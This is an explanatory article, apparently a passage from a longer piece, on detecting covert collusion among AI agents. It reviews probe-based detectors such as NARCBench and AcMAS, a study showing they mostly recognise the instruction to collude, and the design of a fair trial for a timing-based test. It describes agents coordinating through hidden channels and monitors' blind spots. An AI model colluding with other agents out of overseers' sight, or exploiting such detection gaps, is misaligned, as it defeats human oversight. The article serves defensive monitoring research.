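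NARCBench (Rose and colleagues, 2026) uses a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity, and combines the probe's scores for all the agents in a group. Performance is usually reported as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was close to 1 in NARCBench's main tests. Only someone who runs the models can use the probe, which rules out most cases that involve several companies.

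That near-perfect score turned out to depend on the researchers' comparison, in which every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no innocent agent had. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November 2026, separates the instruction from the decision to collude. In its experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, certain agents received the instruction to collude but refused.

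| Detector | Usual comparison | AUROC | Stricter comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench's probe | Colluders and honest agents | Close to 1 | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| A probe trained on refusers as well | Instruction still in the model's input | 1.00 | Instruction removed | 0.61 |
| A rule that only looks at the votes | After the vote | 0.990 | Before the vote | No detection |

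NARCBench's probe couldn't distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude. A second published detector, AcMAS, did little better when the researchers rebuilt it, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Both detectors had mostly learned to recognise the instruction to collude.

The probes were of some use. The researchers also gave agents identical instructions, let each decide whether to join in, and trained a probe on those decisions. With the instruction removed, the probe scored 0.73. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent groups, it caught only 45% of attempts, and even that false alarm rate is too high for an overseer with many pairs to test.

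Reading the public discussion worked much worse. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret choice before the vote. The best method the researchers could build for reading each agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. A timing test wouldn't need colluders to argue in public, but this experiment can't show whether it would do better, because the agents spoke in a fixed order, one message each per round, and couldn't choose when to act.

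These scores can't be ranked against each other or against a timing test, because the detectors were tested on different tasks and used different information. To compare them directly, researchers would need to record times, messages, outcomes and internal activity in the same set of experiments.

### What a fair trial would need

A trial of the waiting-time test should let agents act whenever they like, with real delays for model calls and tools. The researchers would give some groups a covert way to communicate and a reason to use it, then run the test on the action log alone. The result would depend heavily on which innocent groups they chose for comparison.

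The easiest comparison is with agents that have no contact and nothing in common. A timing test would probably do well on these, but that would say little about its value in practice. A more demanding set would include:

- agents that coordinate honestly through a private channel, with permission
- agents that receive the covert message and refuse to act on it
- agents with no contact that respond to the same price feed or run on similar schedules

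*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* uses the first two kinds of group, and the third covers the shared causes that matter most for timing. The test will probably flag many of the honest coordinators, so the researchers should report these alarms separately and see whether checking permissions would clear them.

Refusers also matter because receiving a secret message can change an agent's timing even if the agent doesn't collude. The agent has more text to read and may stop to answer it, which changes when it does everything else. A test could pick up this delay even if the agent ignored the message. An instruction to collude can also cause a delay, since a longer prompt can make a model slower. The researchers could give every agent an equally long instruction, or give all of them the same one and let them choose whether to collude, as in the probe experiment.

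The trial should also count every attempt to coordinate, including failures, and stop the log before the outcome. If two agents agree on who will win an auction, the winning bid shouldn't count as a response. Otherwise the test may only detect who won, like the rule based only on the votes.

Researchers need many innocent groups to establish a low false alarm rate. If a test raises no alarms in 300 independent groups, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1%. For 0.1% they would need about 3,000 groups, and more if there were any alarms. They should then repeat the trial under different conditions. In the probe experiment, the promised false alarm rate no longer held after the researchers reworded the prompts, and they had to recalibrate. A timing test calibrated on a quiet week could fail in the same way when the agents get busier or their schedule changes.
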